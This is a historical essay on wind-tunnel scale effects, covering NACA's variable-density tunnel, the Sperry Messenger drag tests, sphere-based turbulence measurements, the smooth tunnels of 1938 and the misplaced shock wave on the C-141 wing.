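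Most of that factor of 1,088 comes from compression. For a fixed Reynolds number and tunnel size, the power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the pressure, so compression to 15 atmospheres accounts for a factor of about 225. Carbon dioxide contributes a factor of about four, and the cooling less than 1.2. Margoulis concluded that the cooling was not worth the trouble, though engineers returned to cold tunnels half a century later. Munk rejected carbon dioxide because it would have to be stored and sealed in, and because it stops behaving like an ideal gas at lower pressures than air does. He also considered water, whose ratio of viscosity to density is only a thirteenth of air's, but no model could withstand the forces.

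Munk wrote that for many years nobody had thought of compressing the air. *The Wind and Beyond* (Hansen, Taylor and colleagues, 2003), a documentary history of American aerodynamics, reprints a version of Margoulis's paper dated 1920, a year before Munk's proposal, and NASA accepts that the idea was already known. Munk has a much stronger claim to being the first to get such a tunnel built than to originating the idea.

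### Sensitive flows

Experimenters at Göttingen had tested wings in two tunnels over a wide range of conditions. When Munk compared their measurements at equal Reynolds numbers, most agreed but some did not, and people had begun to doubt the law that equal Reynolds numbers produce equal results.

He replied that the law allows two or more flows at the same Reynolds number. Which one occurs can depend on what happened just before, such as whether the wing was at a larger or smaller angle to the stream. The sphere with Prandtl's trip wire behaved like this near its critical range. In other cases earlier conditions have no effect, but a tiny change in the body's shape, its surface smoothness or the air's turbulence is enough to switch the flow.

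Munk did not think this counted against model tests. If the flow around the model is sensitive, the flow around the aircraft will be too at the same Reynolds number, and two apparently identical aircraft may then fly differently. A careful experimenter would notice the sensitivity and report it.

This argument is only partly convincing. An experimenter notices that a flow is sensitive if the results scatter, but a tunnel with a constant amount of turbulence may push the flow into the same state every time. The results would then look steady and still differ from flight. Munk went on to argue that errors from turbulence, tunnel walls and model supports, unlike the error from viscosity, are regular and become small when their causes are small. For turbulence, this is hard to reconcile with his warning about sensitive flows, and the air in NACA's new tunnel proved turbulent enough to distort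 some of its results.

### A tunnel inside a boiler

In October 1921 F. H. Norton, the chief physicist at Langley, complained about the design work in a memorandum that Hansen and colleagues reprint. He wrote that three draftsmen were spending almost all their time on the project with few results, and that Munk seemed to have no clear idea of the engineering, except that he did not want anything Norton or a colleague suggested.

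*The N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Wind Tunnel*, by Jacobs and Abbott, gives March 1923 as the tunnel's completion date. NASA's biography of Munk and the National Park Service's *Variable Density Tunnel* give 1922 as its first year of operation. The later date is more likely, since Jacobs and Abbott worked with the tunnel and Aviation Week (1927) dates the first preliminary tests to about 1923.

The test section was 5 feet across. The wooden tunnel stood inside a steel tank. Only the tank had to hold the pressure, because the compressed air pressed on both sides of the tunnel's walls. Taylor said in his 1925 lecture that at 20 atmospheres "it takes but a small electrical spark to kindle a substantial fire", and he counted this among the little practical difficulties that the staff had overcome. In August 1927 a fire destroyed the tunnel but did little damage to the tank.

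NACA rebuilt the interior with fireproof materials by April 1928 and left the air stream in the test section without walls, which made the balance easier to reach. This version vibrated too much and its air speed was unsteady, so the staff rebuilt much of it again and put the walls back, finishing in December 1930.

In the final version of the tunnel, described by Jacobs and Abbott, the tank was riveted together like a steam boiler, weighed about 100 tons with its contents, and could hold 21 atmospheres. Compressors took about 70 minutes to fill it to 20 atmospheres. A fan sent the air through the test section and back through a ring-shaped passage around it. Nobody could go inside during a test, so the operators looked through small windows and used electric motors to shift the weights on the balance. By the 1940s the tunnel was obsolete, and NACA stripped out the interior and used the tank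 to store compressed air for other tunnels.

### The Messenger with and without its details

The first complete series of tests in the tunnel was on the Sperry Messenger, a small aircraft that NACA was also testing in flight for the US Army. Munk and Walter Diehl report the results in *The Air Forces on a Model of the Sperry Messenger Airplane*. Diehl worked for the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics and had earlier tried to predict scale effects from tests at low Reynolds numbers.

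The Army supplied a one-tenth scale model with a span of 24 inches and no propeller. Its main dimensions were correct, but it left out many small parts, as tunnel models normally did. Munk and Diehl mounted it on two stilts of streamlined wire, which joined its wings to the balance below. They measured the forces at a series of angles of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, and at five pressures between 1 and about 20 atmospheres. They measured the drag of the attachments separately so that they could subtract it. Their Reynolds numbers, based on the front-to-back width of the wing, ran from 189,000 to 3.4 million. The highest corresponds to the full-size Messenger flying at a little over 90 miles an hour, although the air in the tunnel moved at only about 50.

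They then made 31 changes to bring the model closer to the real aircraft. They gave it a new engine with cooling fins and valve gear, hollowed out the cockpit, cut grooves along the hinges of the control surfaces, and added control cables, a fuel drain cock and an oil filler cap. They twisted the ends of the wires to imitate turnbuckles. The changes also included removing a small fin and reshaping the rear edge of the upper wing.

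Three more runs followed, at about 1, 10 and 21 atmospheres. At an angle of attack of zero, the drag coefficients were as follows.

| Reynolds number | Simplified model | Detailed model | Extra drag with details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 to 0.19 million | 0.0701 | 0.0725 | 3% |
| 1.6 to 1.7 million | 0.0468 | 0.0550 | 18% |
| 3.4 to 3.5 million | 0.0423 | 0.0539 | 27% |

The drag coefficients of both models fell as the Reynolds number rose, by 40% for the simplified model but only 26% for the detailed one. The details had almost no effect on drag at atmospheric pressure and a large effect at the Reynolds number of flight. The 3% difference at atmospheric pressure probably overstates the effect of the details, because the detailed model was tested at a slightly lower Reynolds number, which by itself would raise its drag by about 2%.

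An experimenter with an ordinary tunnel could have made all 31 changes, tested the model before and after, and reasonably concluded that small fittings were not worth the trouble. Although the test would have been valid for the model, that conclusion would have been wrong for the aircraft.

The simplified model also had two errors that partly cancelled at low Reynolds numbers. If we take the detailed model's result at a Reynolds number of 3.45 million as the best estimate for the real aircraft, the simplified model overestimated the drag coefficient by 30% in an ordinary tunnel and underestimated it by 22% at the full-scale Reynolds number. Correcting only the Reynolds number would therefore have reduced the error modestly and turned a cautious estimate of performance into an optimistic one. For a given engine power, an aircraft's top speed varies roughly with the inverse cube root of its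 drag coefficient, so a designer who used the lower figure would have overestimated top speed by about 8%.

The same pattern appeared at other angles. At 6 degrees the details added 1% to the drag at the lowest Reynolds number and 15% at the highest. At 12 degrees they added less than 1% at the lowest and 9% at the highest. The percentages shrink at higher angles because a wing has more drag when it produces more lift. At the full-scale Reynolds number, the details added between 0.012 and 0.014 to the drag coefficient at all five angles that Munk and Diehl compared. Such a steady increase would be expected if the extra drag came mainly from the fittings themselves.

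Munk and Diehl found that, at each angle, the drag coefficient varied as the Reynolds number raised to a fixed power, between −0.045 and −0.17 depending on the angle and the version of the model. With a power of −0.10, which they considered typical, a twentyfold rise in Reynolds number cuts the coefficient by 26%. The rule was based on tests at five pressures for the simplified model and only three for the detailed one. It described one aircraft over one range of Reynolds numbers, and no theory guaranteed that it would hold outside that range. The two versions had different powers, so a correction derived from simplified models would have been too large for a real aircraft.

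### What Munk and Diehl could not explain

The researchers expected the changes to add drag overall, and could not fully explain why they added so little at atmospheric pressure. As one possibility, they suggested that the drag coefficients of some new parts might rise with Reynolds number while those of the rest of the model fell. They recommended testing the major changes one at a time, and repeating the work on a very different aircraft, such as a bomber or a simple monoplane.

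They did not discuss one plausible mechanism, which is that the boundary layer on a given model becomes thinner as the Reynolds number rises. A filler cap that sits mostly in slow air at 1 atmosphere would stick out into faster air at 20. Some fittings may also have offset part of their own drag at low Reynolds numbers by making the boundary layer turbulent and so delaying separation behind them, as Prandtl's wire did. The Messenger measurements cannot show whether these effects occurred, because all 31 changes went onto the model together.

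A preliminary study suggested to Munk and Diehl that much of the scale effect came from the struts and wires. If so, designers could correct for part of it with existing data, because experimenters can test a strut or wire separately in an ordinary tunnel at close to its full-scale Reynolds number. But Munk and Diehl warned that results from simplified models at low Reynolds numbers were "without meaning" unless corrected for both the missing parts and the scale effect.

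The flight comparison was the weakest part of the work. Munk and Diehl wrote in their summary that full-scale tunnel data agreed very closely with flight if the model had the right shape. The body of their report was more cautious. There they wrote that the flight research had not gone far enough for a complete comparison, but that on the data available the detailed model was substantially correct and closer to flight than the simplified one. They printed no flight figures beside the tunnel ones, so readers could not judge how close the agreement was. *An Investigation of the Aerodynamic Characteristics of an Airplane* gives NACA's later measurements of the full-size Messenger's lift and drag, made in glides with four sets of wings, including the type on the model.

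### Lift and the choice of wing

Lift changed much less than drag. Munk and Diehl found a negligible scale effect on lift except near its maximum, where the lift coefficient rose by about 4% between the lowest and highest Reynolds numbers. The maximum lift coefficient sets the slowest speed at which an aircraft can fly, and a 4% increase lowers that speed by about 2%. Margoulis had claimed that wings on models produced 30% less lift than they should, but the Messenger tests showed no such shortfall.

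Munk and Diehl suspected that the result depended on the wing, and later tests in the tunnel supported them. In *Characteristics of Propeller Sections Tested in the Variable Density Wind Tunnel*, Jacobs compared six wing sections of the same family, with thicknesses from 4% to 20% of their front-to-back width, at pressures of 1 and about 20 atmospheres. With the increase in pressure, the maximum lift coefficient rose from 1.24 to 1.44 for the 10% section and from 1.34 to 1.49 for the 12% section, but fell from 1.46 to 1.18 for the thickest. At low pressure, the thickest section's lift rose to its maximum and then suddenly dropped by half, while at high pressure it levelled off earlier and declined gradually.

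Tests in an ordinary tunnel would have led a designer to pick the thickest of these sections for its high lift, but at 20 atmospheres it had less lift than either of the other two. No single correction factor could have prevented this error, because the scale effect was positive for some sections in the family and negative for others. Taylor also found that scale effects were larger on a thick wing section than on a thin one, and that they grew more slowly as the Reynolds number rose. He warned against extrapolating from the Reynolds numbers of ordinary tunnels to much higher ones.

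NACA later checked the tunnel's maximum lift measurements against flight tests of a Fairchild cabin monoplane, whose wing had a thick German section, the Göttingen 387. *Lift and drag characteristics of a cabin monoplane* gives a maximum lift coefficient of 1.50 for the aircraft in flight and 1.56 for the wing section in the tunnel. The 4% difference is encouraging, but the comparison was between a complete aircraft and a wing alone, so the fuselage could have hidden or exaggerated an error in the tunnel measurements.

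## Turbulence in the tunnel and the errors it caused

The variable-density tunnel could match the Reynolds number of flight, but its air was much more turbulent than the atmosphere. This violated a condition for dynamic similarity, that the oncoming stream must be the same in the tunnel as in flight. Engineers learned how much this mattered by testing spheres again.

In the early 1920s, laboratories' results for spheres still differed proportionally more than their results for any other object they all tested. Bacon and Reid, working at Langley, suspected that more variables mattered than earlier experimenters had assumed. They separately varied the sphere's size, its support and the unsteadiness of the air, tested a sphere in the variable-density tunnel, and finally dropped spheres from an aeroplane.

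### How a support can double the drag

Bacon and Reid used two varnished maple spheres, 15 and 20 centimetres across, each supported from behind by a rod, where the air has already left the surface. They placed a fine honeycomb, a block of narrow parallel tubes, upstream to straighten the flow. When they plotted the drag coefficients against the Reynolds number, the results for the two spheres fell almost on one curve, as dimensional analysis requires.

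A sphere had about two and a half times as much drag with its support rod at right angles to the stream as with the rod behind it, even after the rod's own drag was subtracted. Attaching a single wire less than half a millimetre thick to the 20-centimetre sphere could also more than double the drag. The wire's own drag was at most 3 or 4% of the total, and its far end was fastened to the balance so that it could not hold the sphere back.

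These large effects appeared only above the critical Reynolds number. The boundary layer is already turbulent there, so a wire can no longer reduce the drag the way Prandtl's ring did. It only makes the air separate too early.

Almost all the earlier laboratories whose apparatus Bacon and Reid knew about had used a rod across the stream or wires attached at or ahead of the equator, so their figures for the low-drag flow were doubtful. But the supports could not explain why the drag fell at different Reynolds numbers in different laboratories, because the wire moved the crisis only slightly. Hoerner (1935), in *Tests of Spheres with Reference to Reynolds Number, Turbulence, and Surface Roughness*, reached a similar result in Germany with rods of several thicknesses behind the sphere. Thick rods cut the drag after the crisis by more than half, but only the thickest, over a third of the sphere's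 diameter, seemed to make the crisis come slightly earlier.

### Spheres in unsteady air

Stream turbulence, the unsteadiness in the air before it reaches the model, had a much larger effect on the position of the crisis. Engineers often define the critical Reynolds number of a sphere as the one at which its drag coefficient has fallen to 0.3. Bacon and Reid's measurements put this number at about 250,000 for the 20-centimetre sphere in a tunnel with no honeycomb near the model, and at about 175,000 with the fine honeycomb in place. The honeycomb straightened the stream but also filled it with small eddies. A wire screen lowered the critical value further, especially when it stood close to the sphere.

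The size of the eddies also affected the results. Without the fine honeycomb, the drag coefficients of the two spheres no longer fell on one curve. At a Reynolds number of about 280,000, the smaller sphere's drag coefficient was roughly a quarter higher than the larger sphere's. Bacon and Reid pointed out that the eddies in a given tunnel do not shrink with the model. Two spheres of different sizes at the same Reynolds number therefore meet eddies that differ in size relative to the spheres, though the difference hardly matters if the eddies are fine enough.

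For comparison with still air, Bacon and Reid had results from their NACA colleagues Crowley and Brown, who in 1922 had towed spheres below an aeroplane on a single piano wire and calculated the drag from the wire's angle. Bacon and Reid also dropped spheres from 1,000 to 3,000 feet on nearly windless days. Two observers followed each sphere through binoculars mounted on instruments that recorded the angle of sight at regular intervals. Bacon and Reid used these records to calculate the sphere's speed, and from that its drag.

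The spheres were made of wax, rubber or wood. One rubber ball, which the experimenters had filled with sand and patched, corkscrewed as it fell. The wax spheres gave scattered results. The wooden ones gave more regular results and reached a Reynolds number of 1.5 million before they were destroyed.

In the towing tests, the drag fell at a Reynolds number of about 375,000. Bacon and Reid put the corresponding figure at 300,000 for Göttingen and 200,000 for Eiffel's tunnel, whose air was known to be very turbulent. (Eiffel's figure is for a 33-centimetre sphere, and his 16.2-centimetre sphere had an even lower critical value.) Such differences could greatly affect measured drag. The slowest wax sphere had a drag coefficient of about 0.40 in free air at a Reynolds number of 347,000, while a maple sphere of the same size had one of about 0.11 at nearly the same Reynolds number in the tunnel without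 a honeycomb.

Hasselberg and Birkeland had earlier timed hydrogen balloons rising through still air and found a conflicting critical value of about 275,000. Their results were irregular, and Bacon and Reid doubted whether they had located the crisis at all. Hoerner's later tests in flight support the higher figure. With carefully polished spheres, he found values between 395,000 and 405,000 in both still air and unobstructed wind, and 390,000 even in squally weather. Gusts that shake an aeroplane are apparently too large to disturb the thin boundary layer of a sphere.

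Bacon and Reid concluded that no existing tunnel came close to the smoothness of the atmosphere. They were too optimistic about the variable-density tunnel. Its original honeycomb had failed to stop the air from swirling behind the propeller, so they had added a coarse one just ahead of the sphere. They expected the new honeycomb to make the stream turbulent but said it was temporary and need not affect future tests. The tunnel was still very turbulent when NACA used it for its main series of wing tests.

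### The sphere as a gauge

If a sphere's critical Reynolds number depends on the turbulence of the stream, an experimenter can use it to measure that turbulence. Prandtl had suggested this in 1914. The experimenter raises the speed until the drag coefficient falls to 0.3 and compares the Reynolds number at that point with the value in free air. The ratio is called the turbulence factor:

turbulence factor = critical Re in free air / critical Re in the tunnel

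A tunnel's turbulence factor is the critical Reynolds number in free air divided by the critical Reynolds number in the tunnel, so a perfectly smooth tunnel has a factor of 1. Universities still teach this method. NCSU's laboratory handout for engineering students, *Wind Tunnel Turbulence Study* (2018), uses a free-air value of 385,000. *The Langley Two-Dimensional Low-Turbulence Pressure Tunnel* (von Doenhoff and Abbott, 1947) gives a critical value of only 150,000 for the variable-density tunnel. Dividing 385,000 by each laboratory's figure gives the factors below.

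| Tunnel | Critical Reynolds number | Turbulence factor | Source of the critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACA variable-density | 150,000 | 2.6 | von Doenhoff and Abbott |
| Eiffel, Auteuil | 200,000 | 1.9 | Bacon and Reid |
| Göttingen | 300,000 | 1.3 | Bacon and Reid |
| German aviation institute (DVL), 1.2-metre | 360,000 | 1.1 | Hoerner |

The next step was bolder. Turbulence makes the boundary layer change from laminar to turbulent earlier, and so does a higher Reynolds number. Engineers therefore multiplied the Reynolds number of a test by the turbulence factor and called the product the effective Reynolds number, meaning the Reynolds number in smooth air at which the model should behave in the same way. NACA's published factor for the variable-density tunnel was 2.64. The tunnel's standard wing tests took place at a Reynolds number of about 3 million, so

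effective Re = 2.64 × 3,000,000 ≈ 7,900,000

On this view, a designer should compare the results with an aircraft flying at 7.9 million and not with one at 3 million.

A sphere used to measure a tunnel's turbulence is also sensitive to surface roughness and sound. Hoerner found that roughness lowers the sphere's critical Reynolds number about as much as turbulence does, so the sphere has to be polished to a mirror finish. He also lowered the critical Reynolds number of a 15-centimetre sphere from 350,000 to 240,000 by sounding a loud whistle. An experimenter who did not know about the whistle would have attributed the drop to turbulence.

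### Correcting the wing data

NACA could check its wing results in the full-scale tunnel at Langley, which opened in 1931. Its test section, 30 feet high and 60 feet wide, could hold a complete aircraft, and the airflow was much smoother. NACA could test the same wing section in both tunnels at overlapping Reynolds numbers. If the Reynolds number alone had mattered, the two sets of results would have agreed without correction.

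For an ordinary wing section, maximum lift rises with the Reynolds number because an earlier transition delays separation. Turbulence in the variable-density tunnel had the same effect, so the measured maximum lift was too high for the stated Reynolds number. Plotting the results against the effective Reynolds number shifted them to higher Reynolds numbers and brought them closer to those from the smoother tunnel. Von Doenhoff and Abbott judged that this correction worked for the maximum lift of some types of section.

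Correcting for tunnel turbulence by assigning measurements to a higher Reynolds number did not work satisfactorily for drag. A turbulent stream raises the friction drag of a wing by shortening the laminar part of the boundary layer. A higher Reynolds number also shortens the laminar part, but it lowers the friction coefficient of the turbulent part, which stream turbulence does not do. A drag measured at a Reynolds number of 3 million is therefore too high when relabeled as belonging to 7.9 million, because the friction of the turbulent part is still that of the lower Reynolds number.

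This error is easy to estimate for a thin flat plate with a fully turbulent boundary layer on both sides. The plate's drag coefficient falls by about 0.0011 between the two Reynolds numbers, from 0.0073 to 0.0062. An engineer can subtract that amount, but the correction is large, because the whole drag coefficient of a good wing section was then about 0.006. The subtraction is right only if the boundary layer on the real wing becomes turbulent as early as the sphere test implies, which may not happen on a wing shaped to keep the layer laminar for as long as possible.

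Besides turbulence, interference from the model's supports also caused errors in the data. Bacon and Reid had found this problem with spheres, and Jacobs revised the wing results again to allow for it in *Airfoil Section Data Obtained in the N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Tunnel*.

### Measuring the turbulence itself

Hugh Dryden, a physicist at the US Bureau of Standards, wanted to measure turbulence without relying on its effect on a body. He used a hot-wire anemometer, a fine wire heated by an electric current. Faster air cools the wire more, so its electrical behaviour follows rapid changes in air speed. Dryden expressed turbulence as the average fluctuation in speed divided by the average speed.

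In *Effect of Turbulence in Wind-Tunnel Measurements* (1931), Kuethe and Dryden produced a curve that converts a sphere's measured drag into a figure for turbulence. They also measured how turbulence affects airship models, whose test results had caused a dispute much like the one over Eiffel's spheres. From 1923, Britain's National Physical Laboratory had sent two such models to wind tunnels around the world. American results differed from the mean by as much as 50%, and Kuethe and Dryden traced the differences to turbulence.

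Dryden extended the curve by rebuilding the Bureau's 54-inch tunnel. In *Reduction of Turbulence in Wind Tunnels*, he describes how his section tried six arrangements over 18 months, taking sphere and hot-wire measurements at up to three places in each. Thirteen pairs of readings fell on one smooth curve to within about 0.2 percentage points of turbulence, the accuracy he claimed for them. Six lay near the limit of that accuracy, and Dryden thought the frequency of the fluctuations might explain why. His instrument began to lose sensitivity above 100 cycles a second, and other researchers suspected that much faster fluctuations were the ones that disturbed a boundary layer.

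The experiments also showed how to make a tunnel's airflow smoother. Changing the size and shape of the honeycomb's tubes made little difference. Moving the honeycomb further upstream helped, because the eddies had more time to die away. The best workable arrangement had a new entrance with about five times the area of the test section and the honeycomb at its mouth, where the air moved slowly. With no upstream honeycomb, the flow was even smoother most of the time, but repeated bursts of disturbance made the sphere jerk about, and Dryden's staff found the tunnel impractical to use this way.

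A single figure for the strength of the fluctuations turned out not to be enough. Hoerner found that large spheres had lower critical Reynolds numbers than small ones in the same tunnel. Dryden, Schubauer and colleagues (1937), in *Measurements of Intensity and Scale of Wind-Tunnel Turbulence*, explained this by measuring the size of the eddies as well. They placed two hot wires side by side and increased the distance between them until the readings no longer rose and fell together. The critical Reynolds number then proved to depend on a combination proposed by the Cambridge physicist G. I. Taylor:

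(u′/U) × (d/L)^(1/5)

Here u′ is the typical fluctuation in speed, U the average speed, d the sphere's diameter and L the typical size of the eddies. Doubling d multiplies the combination by 1.15, so it has the same effect as making the fluctuations 15% stronger.

If two spheres can give one tunnel two different turbulence factors, there is little reason to expect either to be exactly right for a wing. *The effect of wind tunnel turbulence upon the forces measured on models* describes tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that confirmed that the scale of turbulence had a marked effect on two wing sections and a streamlined strut.

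### Correcting towards a known answer

A sceptic could object that the effective Reynolds number was a fudge, because engineers knew what the smoother tunnel and flight tests had shown and had found a number that moved the bad results towards the good ones. Dryden had warned against a similar practice. He called it "a specious argument" when several laboratories claimed that the turbulence in their tunnels was exactly that of the atmosphere because their extrapolated results agreed with full-scale ones in a few cases.

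His example was an airship model. In a very turbulent tunnel, its drag coefficient is high and falls as the Reynolds number rises, so an experimenter who extends the curve to full scale predicts a much lower value than the one measured. In a smooth tunnel, the coefficient is low from the start and changes little, so the experimenter predicts about the measured value. The two predictions may agree even though the measurements differ widely, so an experimenter could not tell from agreement with the real airship which tunnel had the right flow.

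The turbulence factor is less open to this charge because it can be determined without testing any wing. The sphere measurements alone give 2.6, close to the published 2.64. Applying a factor found on spheres to the lift of wings was a real test because it could have failed, as it did for drag. The hot wire provided another check because it measured the fluctuations without relying on the forces on any body. These checks established that turbulence was a real cause of the errors, but they gave much weaker support to the idea that one number could remove them.

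Engineers also disagreed about whether a tunnel's airstream should be smooth. Since the boundary layer on a full-size aircraft is mostly turbulent, some wanted very turbulent tunnels that would produce the same kind of layer on a model. Dryden replied that the resemblance was superficial, because turbulent layers differ from one another in thickness, friction and speed. He also quoted Carl Wieselsberger, who had worked with Prandtl on spheres. Wieselsberger pointed out that engineers often used tunnels to test full-size parts such as radiators and landing gear, for which added turbulence gives a wrong result. An experimenter can always make a smooth stream turbulent by putting a screen in it, but cannot easily make a turbulent stream smooth.

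Constant turbulence in a tunnel can distort a whole series of experiments without making the results scatter, and poorly chosen training settings can do the same to experiments on small neural networks.

### The smooth tunnels of 1938

Removing the turbulence was the surest way to find out how it had affected the drag measurements, and Langley completed a tunnel for this purpose in April 1938. Von Doenhoff and Abbott describe a wooden tunnel with a test section three feet wide and seven and a half feet high, which the wing spanned from wall to wall. The air passed through a honeycomb and dense screens in a chamber with nearly 20 times the area of the test section.

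In June 1938 the first wing section tested in the low-turbulence tunnel had a drag coefficient of 0.0030, about half the lowest value previously measured for a section of comparable thickness. Comparing this drag with the known friction of laminar and turbulent layers showed that the flow was laminar over more than half the surface. The result was due partly to the smoother air and partly to the section itself, a new type designed for low drag. The section's advantage depended on laminar flow, which a turbulent tunnel would have destroyed, so designers who relied on such a tunnel could have rejected the best shape available to them.

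The tunnel's air was still more turbulent than the atmosphere. Von Doenhoff and Abbott found that laminar boundary layers survived up to a Reynolds number, based on the layer's thickness, of about 5,000 in the tunnel and between 7,500 and 9,000 in flight. The staff decided to add more screens, but a screen's own wires can shed eddies. In a smoke tunnel, they found that a coarse screen with wires a tenth of an inch thick began to shed eddies when the air moved faster than about 3 feet a second.

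A low Reynolds number was an advantage here, so the new screens used wire only 0.0065 inches thick, with 30 meshes to the inch instead of two. Each was almost an exact small copy of the coarse screen, so the thinner wire should raise the critical speed to about 46 feet a second. At the tunnel's top speed of 155 miles an hour, the air in the wide chamber moved at only about 12, well below that.

Seven of these screens were in place by October 1940, and hot-wire measurements showed that the fluctuations had fallen to about a tenth of their earlier level, or 0.01 to 0.02% of the stream speed. The staff tested one wing section before and after the change, with the model in the same condition. With the screens, its drag did not begin to rise until a markedly higher Reynolds number. This is better evidence than the 1938 record, because only the air had changed. The air was now too smooth for the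 sphere to measure its turbulence.

Dryden's new tunnel at the Bureau of Standards, also completed in 1938, made it possible to test a theory of how turbulence begins. In 1929 the German theorist Walter Tollmien had calculated that a laminar layer becomes unstable above a certain Reynolds number, when small waves in it grow and eventually lead to turbulence. According to the Dryden Wind Tunnel's *History*, Galen Schubauer and Harold Skramstad first observed these waves in this tunnel, and their frequencies agreed well with the theory. When they deliberately raised the turbulence, they could measure only a single point. They noted that similar turbulence in all other tunnels would have made the discovery impossible there.

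## The misplaced shock wave on the C-141 wing

By the 1960s, jet transports flew fast enough for the air's compressibility to matter as well as its friction. In 1966, NASA published a comparison of wind tunnel and flight results for the C-141, Lockheed's four-engined military transport. In the tunnel tests, which matched the aircraft's Mach number but not its Reynolds number, the shock wave on the wing was well ahead of its position in flight.

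### Supersonic air over a subsonic wing

Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so an aircraft can fly slower than sound and still have supersonic air above its wings. The supersonic pocket usually ends in a shock wave, where the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. Engineers call this mixture of subsonic and supersonic flow transonic.

The pressure jumps where the boundary layer passes under the shock. Air next to the surface always moves slower than sound, so the higher pressure can spread forward through it and thicken the layer ahead of the shock. According to *Separation in transonic flow* (Elsenaar, 1997), this slow part takes up about a third of the thickness of a laminar layer but only about a tenth of a turbulent one. If the shock is strong enough, the layer separates beneath it. The flow may return to the surface further back, or it may stay separated as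 far as the trailing edge (the rear edge of the wing), in which case the wing loses lift.

Elsenaar, who worked at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, also describes a test from around 1950 in which Helen Gamble and Barry Haines studied a wing section in a tunnel at Farnborough in England. They put a band of roughness at 8% of the chord (the distance from the front edge of a wing to the rear edge) to make the boundary layer turbulent. The flow separated over the rear of the section and the lift fell significantly. Engineers had expected such a band to imitate a higher Reynolds number and delay separation, as Prandtl's trip wire had done.

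Gamble soon realised that a turbulent layer responds to a shock differently from a laminar one. A turbulent layer also grows faster, so if it starts near the front of a small model, it is too thick by the time it reaches the rear. Experimenters nevertheless usually placed a strip near the front edge, because the layer on a large aircraft is turbulent almost from the front and because a strip kept the point of transition from moving between tests.

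### Tunnel and flight compared

Loving (1966), in *Wind-Tunnel-Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow*, compared tunnel and flight pressures along the top of the wing, about 40% of the way from the aircraft's centre line to the wing tip. The model had a transition strip near the front edge of its wing. At Mach 0.75, with no supersonic flow over the wing, the pressures varied along the chord in much the same way in the tunnel and in flight.

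At Mach 0.85, a little above cruising speed, the flight and tunnel results differed. The air over the real wing reached about Mach 1.32, and the shock and the separation behind it were about 20% of the chord further back than on the model, or about a metre on a wing five metres from front to back. The lift coefficient was 0.34 in flight and 0.24 in the tunnel, although the fuselage was at about the same angle in both.

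Loving wrote only of "a cargo-transport airplane". Cahill and Connor, who worked for Lockheed, name the C-141 in *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation* (1979) and say that the shock was 20% of the chord further back "in some cases". The 20% figure is therefore an example of how large the error could be, not an average.

When the shock moves back, so does the centre of pressure, the point where the lift effectively acts. The real aircraft therefore tended to pitch nose-down more strongly than the tunnel tests had predicted, and the loads on its structure also differed from the predictions. Cahill and Connor point out that such differences are likely to be greatest at high speed, high lift and high dynamic pressure, the conditions that determine how strong a wing has to be.

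### Moving the roughness strip

Loving first checked whether the real wing had simply bent into a different shape. Tunnel tests with several amounts of twist showed that flexibility explained little of the difference. He then turned to the thickness of the boundary layer relative to the chord, which for a turbulent layer varies roughly as

relative thickness ∝ 1/Re^(1/5)

The C-141 data that Cahill and Connor later used covered Reynolds numbers from 3 million in tunnels to 75 million in flight, a factor of 25. The fifth root of 25 is 1.9, so the boundary layer on the model would be almost twice as thick, relative to the wing, as on the aircraft. A thicker layer separates sooner, and the separated air pushes the outer flow away from the surface, which moves the shock forward.

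Separation behind a shock can move the shock itself. Cahill and Connor explain that the shock has to stand where its pressure jump fits both the supersonic flow ahead of it and the subsonic flow behind it. In one test, experimenters fitted a C-141 model with vortex generators, small vanes that stir fast air into the boundary layer, at 70% of the chord, behind the shock. The vanes eliminated the separation at the trailing edge, and the shock moved.

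If thickness was the cause, a thinner layer on the model should put the shock in the right place. In a tunnel at Langley, Loving moved the strip back from 7.5% to 50% of the chord. This left more of the layer laminar and gave the turbulent part less distance to grow, and the shock moved back too. When he removed the strip, transition occurred at about half the chord, and the shock was almost exactly where it had been in flight. Loving calculated that the layer at the trailing edge then had the same relative thickness as on the aircraft.

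In the same series, a narrow strip of grit changed the predicted performance as much as a major redesign might. At an angle of 2 degrees, the model without a strip had a lift-to-drag ratio about 20% higher than the model with a strip in the usual place, and its centre of pressure was 11% further back.

Loving knew the flight result before he moved the strip, so he could have found a position that matched it by luck. The thickness calculation makes this less likely, because it did not depend on where the shock was. Still, the match covered one wing in one flight condition, and he called his conclusion tentative. In the interim, he advised testing every model with transition at several positions. An experimenter would then learn how sensitive the result was to the transition position, even without knowing which position was right.

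Blackwell (1969), in *Preliminary Study of Effects of Reynolds Number and Boundary-Layer Transition Location*, ran a better-controlled test in the same tunnel, using a wing section from the T-33 jet trainer. By varying the tunnel's pressure, he could compare Reynolds numbers of 16.8 million and 3 million on a single model. With the strip at 5% of the chord, the results at 16.8 million agreed well with measurements from a T-33 in flight, so he treated them as full-scale results.

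At a Reynolds number of 3 million, with the strip still at 5% of the chord and the tunnel at Mach 0.80, the separation was much larger and the shock was too far forward. Moving the strip to about 45% made the shock, the pressure at the trailing edge and the boundary layer there agree well with the full-scale results. At Mach 0.75 and an angle of 3 degrees, the best position was 40%.

Since the best position varied, a designer needed a way to calculate it without already knowing the full-scale result. Blackwell's rule was to use the position at which theory predicted the same boundary layer "shape factor" at the trailing edge of the model and the aircraft. The shape factor describes how speed varies through the layer and indicates how close the layer is to separating. He matched it at the trailing edge because oil on the model showed that separation began there, not at the shock.

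This repair corrects the flow over the rear of the wing by introducing an error at the front, where the model's boundary layer is laminar and the aircraft's is turbulent. It works only if the model's layer stays laminar as far as the strip. The strip must also stay ahead of the shock, because a laminar layer meeting the shock would cause the behaviour that had surprised Gamble and Haines.

### Filling the gap between tunnel and flight

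In 1975 Lockheed tested a half-model of the C-141, with one wing, at Reynolds numbers between those of the earlier tunnel tests and those of flight. Cahill and Connor report that the Reynolds number accounted for the whole discrepancy once the researchers compared each part of the wing at the same local angle to the air. That angle varies because wings twist under load and tunnel walls bend the airflow. The researchers inferred it from the pressure at 30% of the chord.

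The tests also showed that nobody could have predicted the flight result by extending the tunnel curves, because the effect of Reynolds number on separation varied too much from case to case. Cahill and Connor therefore looked for a combination of measurements that would make the data follow a regular pattern. For the C-141 and the larger C-5, they plotted the pressure at the trailing edge against a quantity that combined the flight Mach number with the strength of the shock. At each point along the span, the results for different speeds and angles fell on a single curve. A higher Reynolds number shifted this curve without changing its shape.

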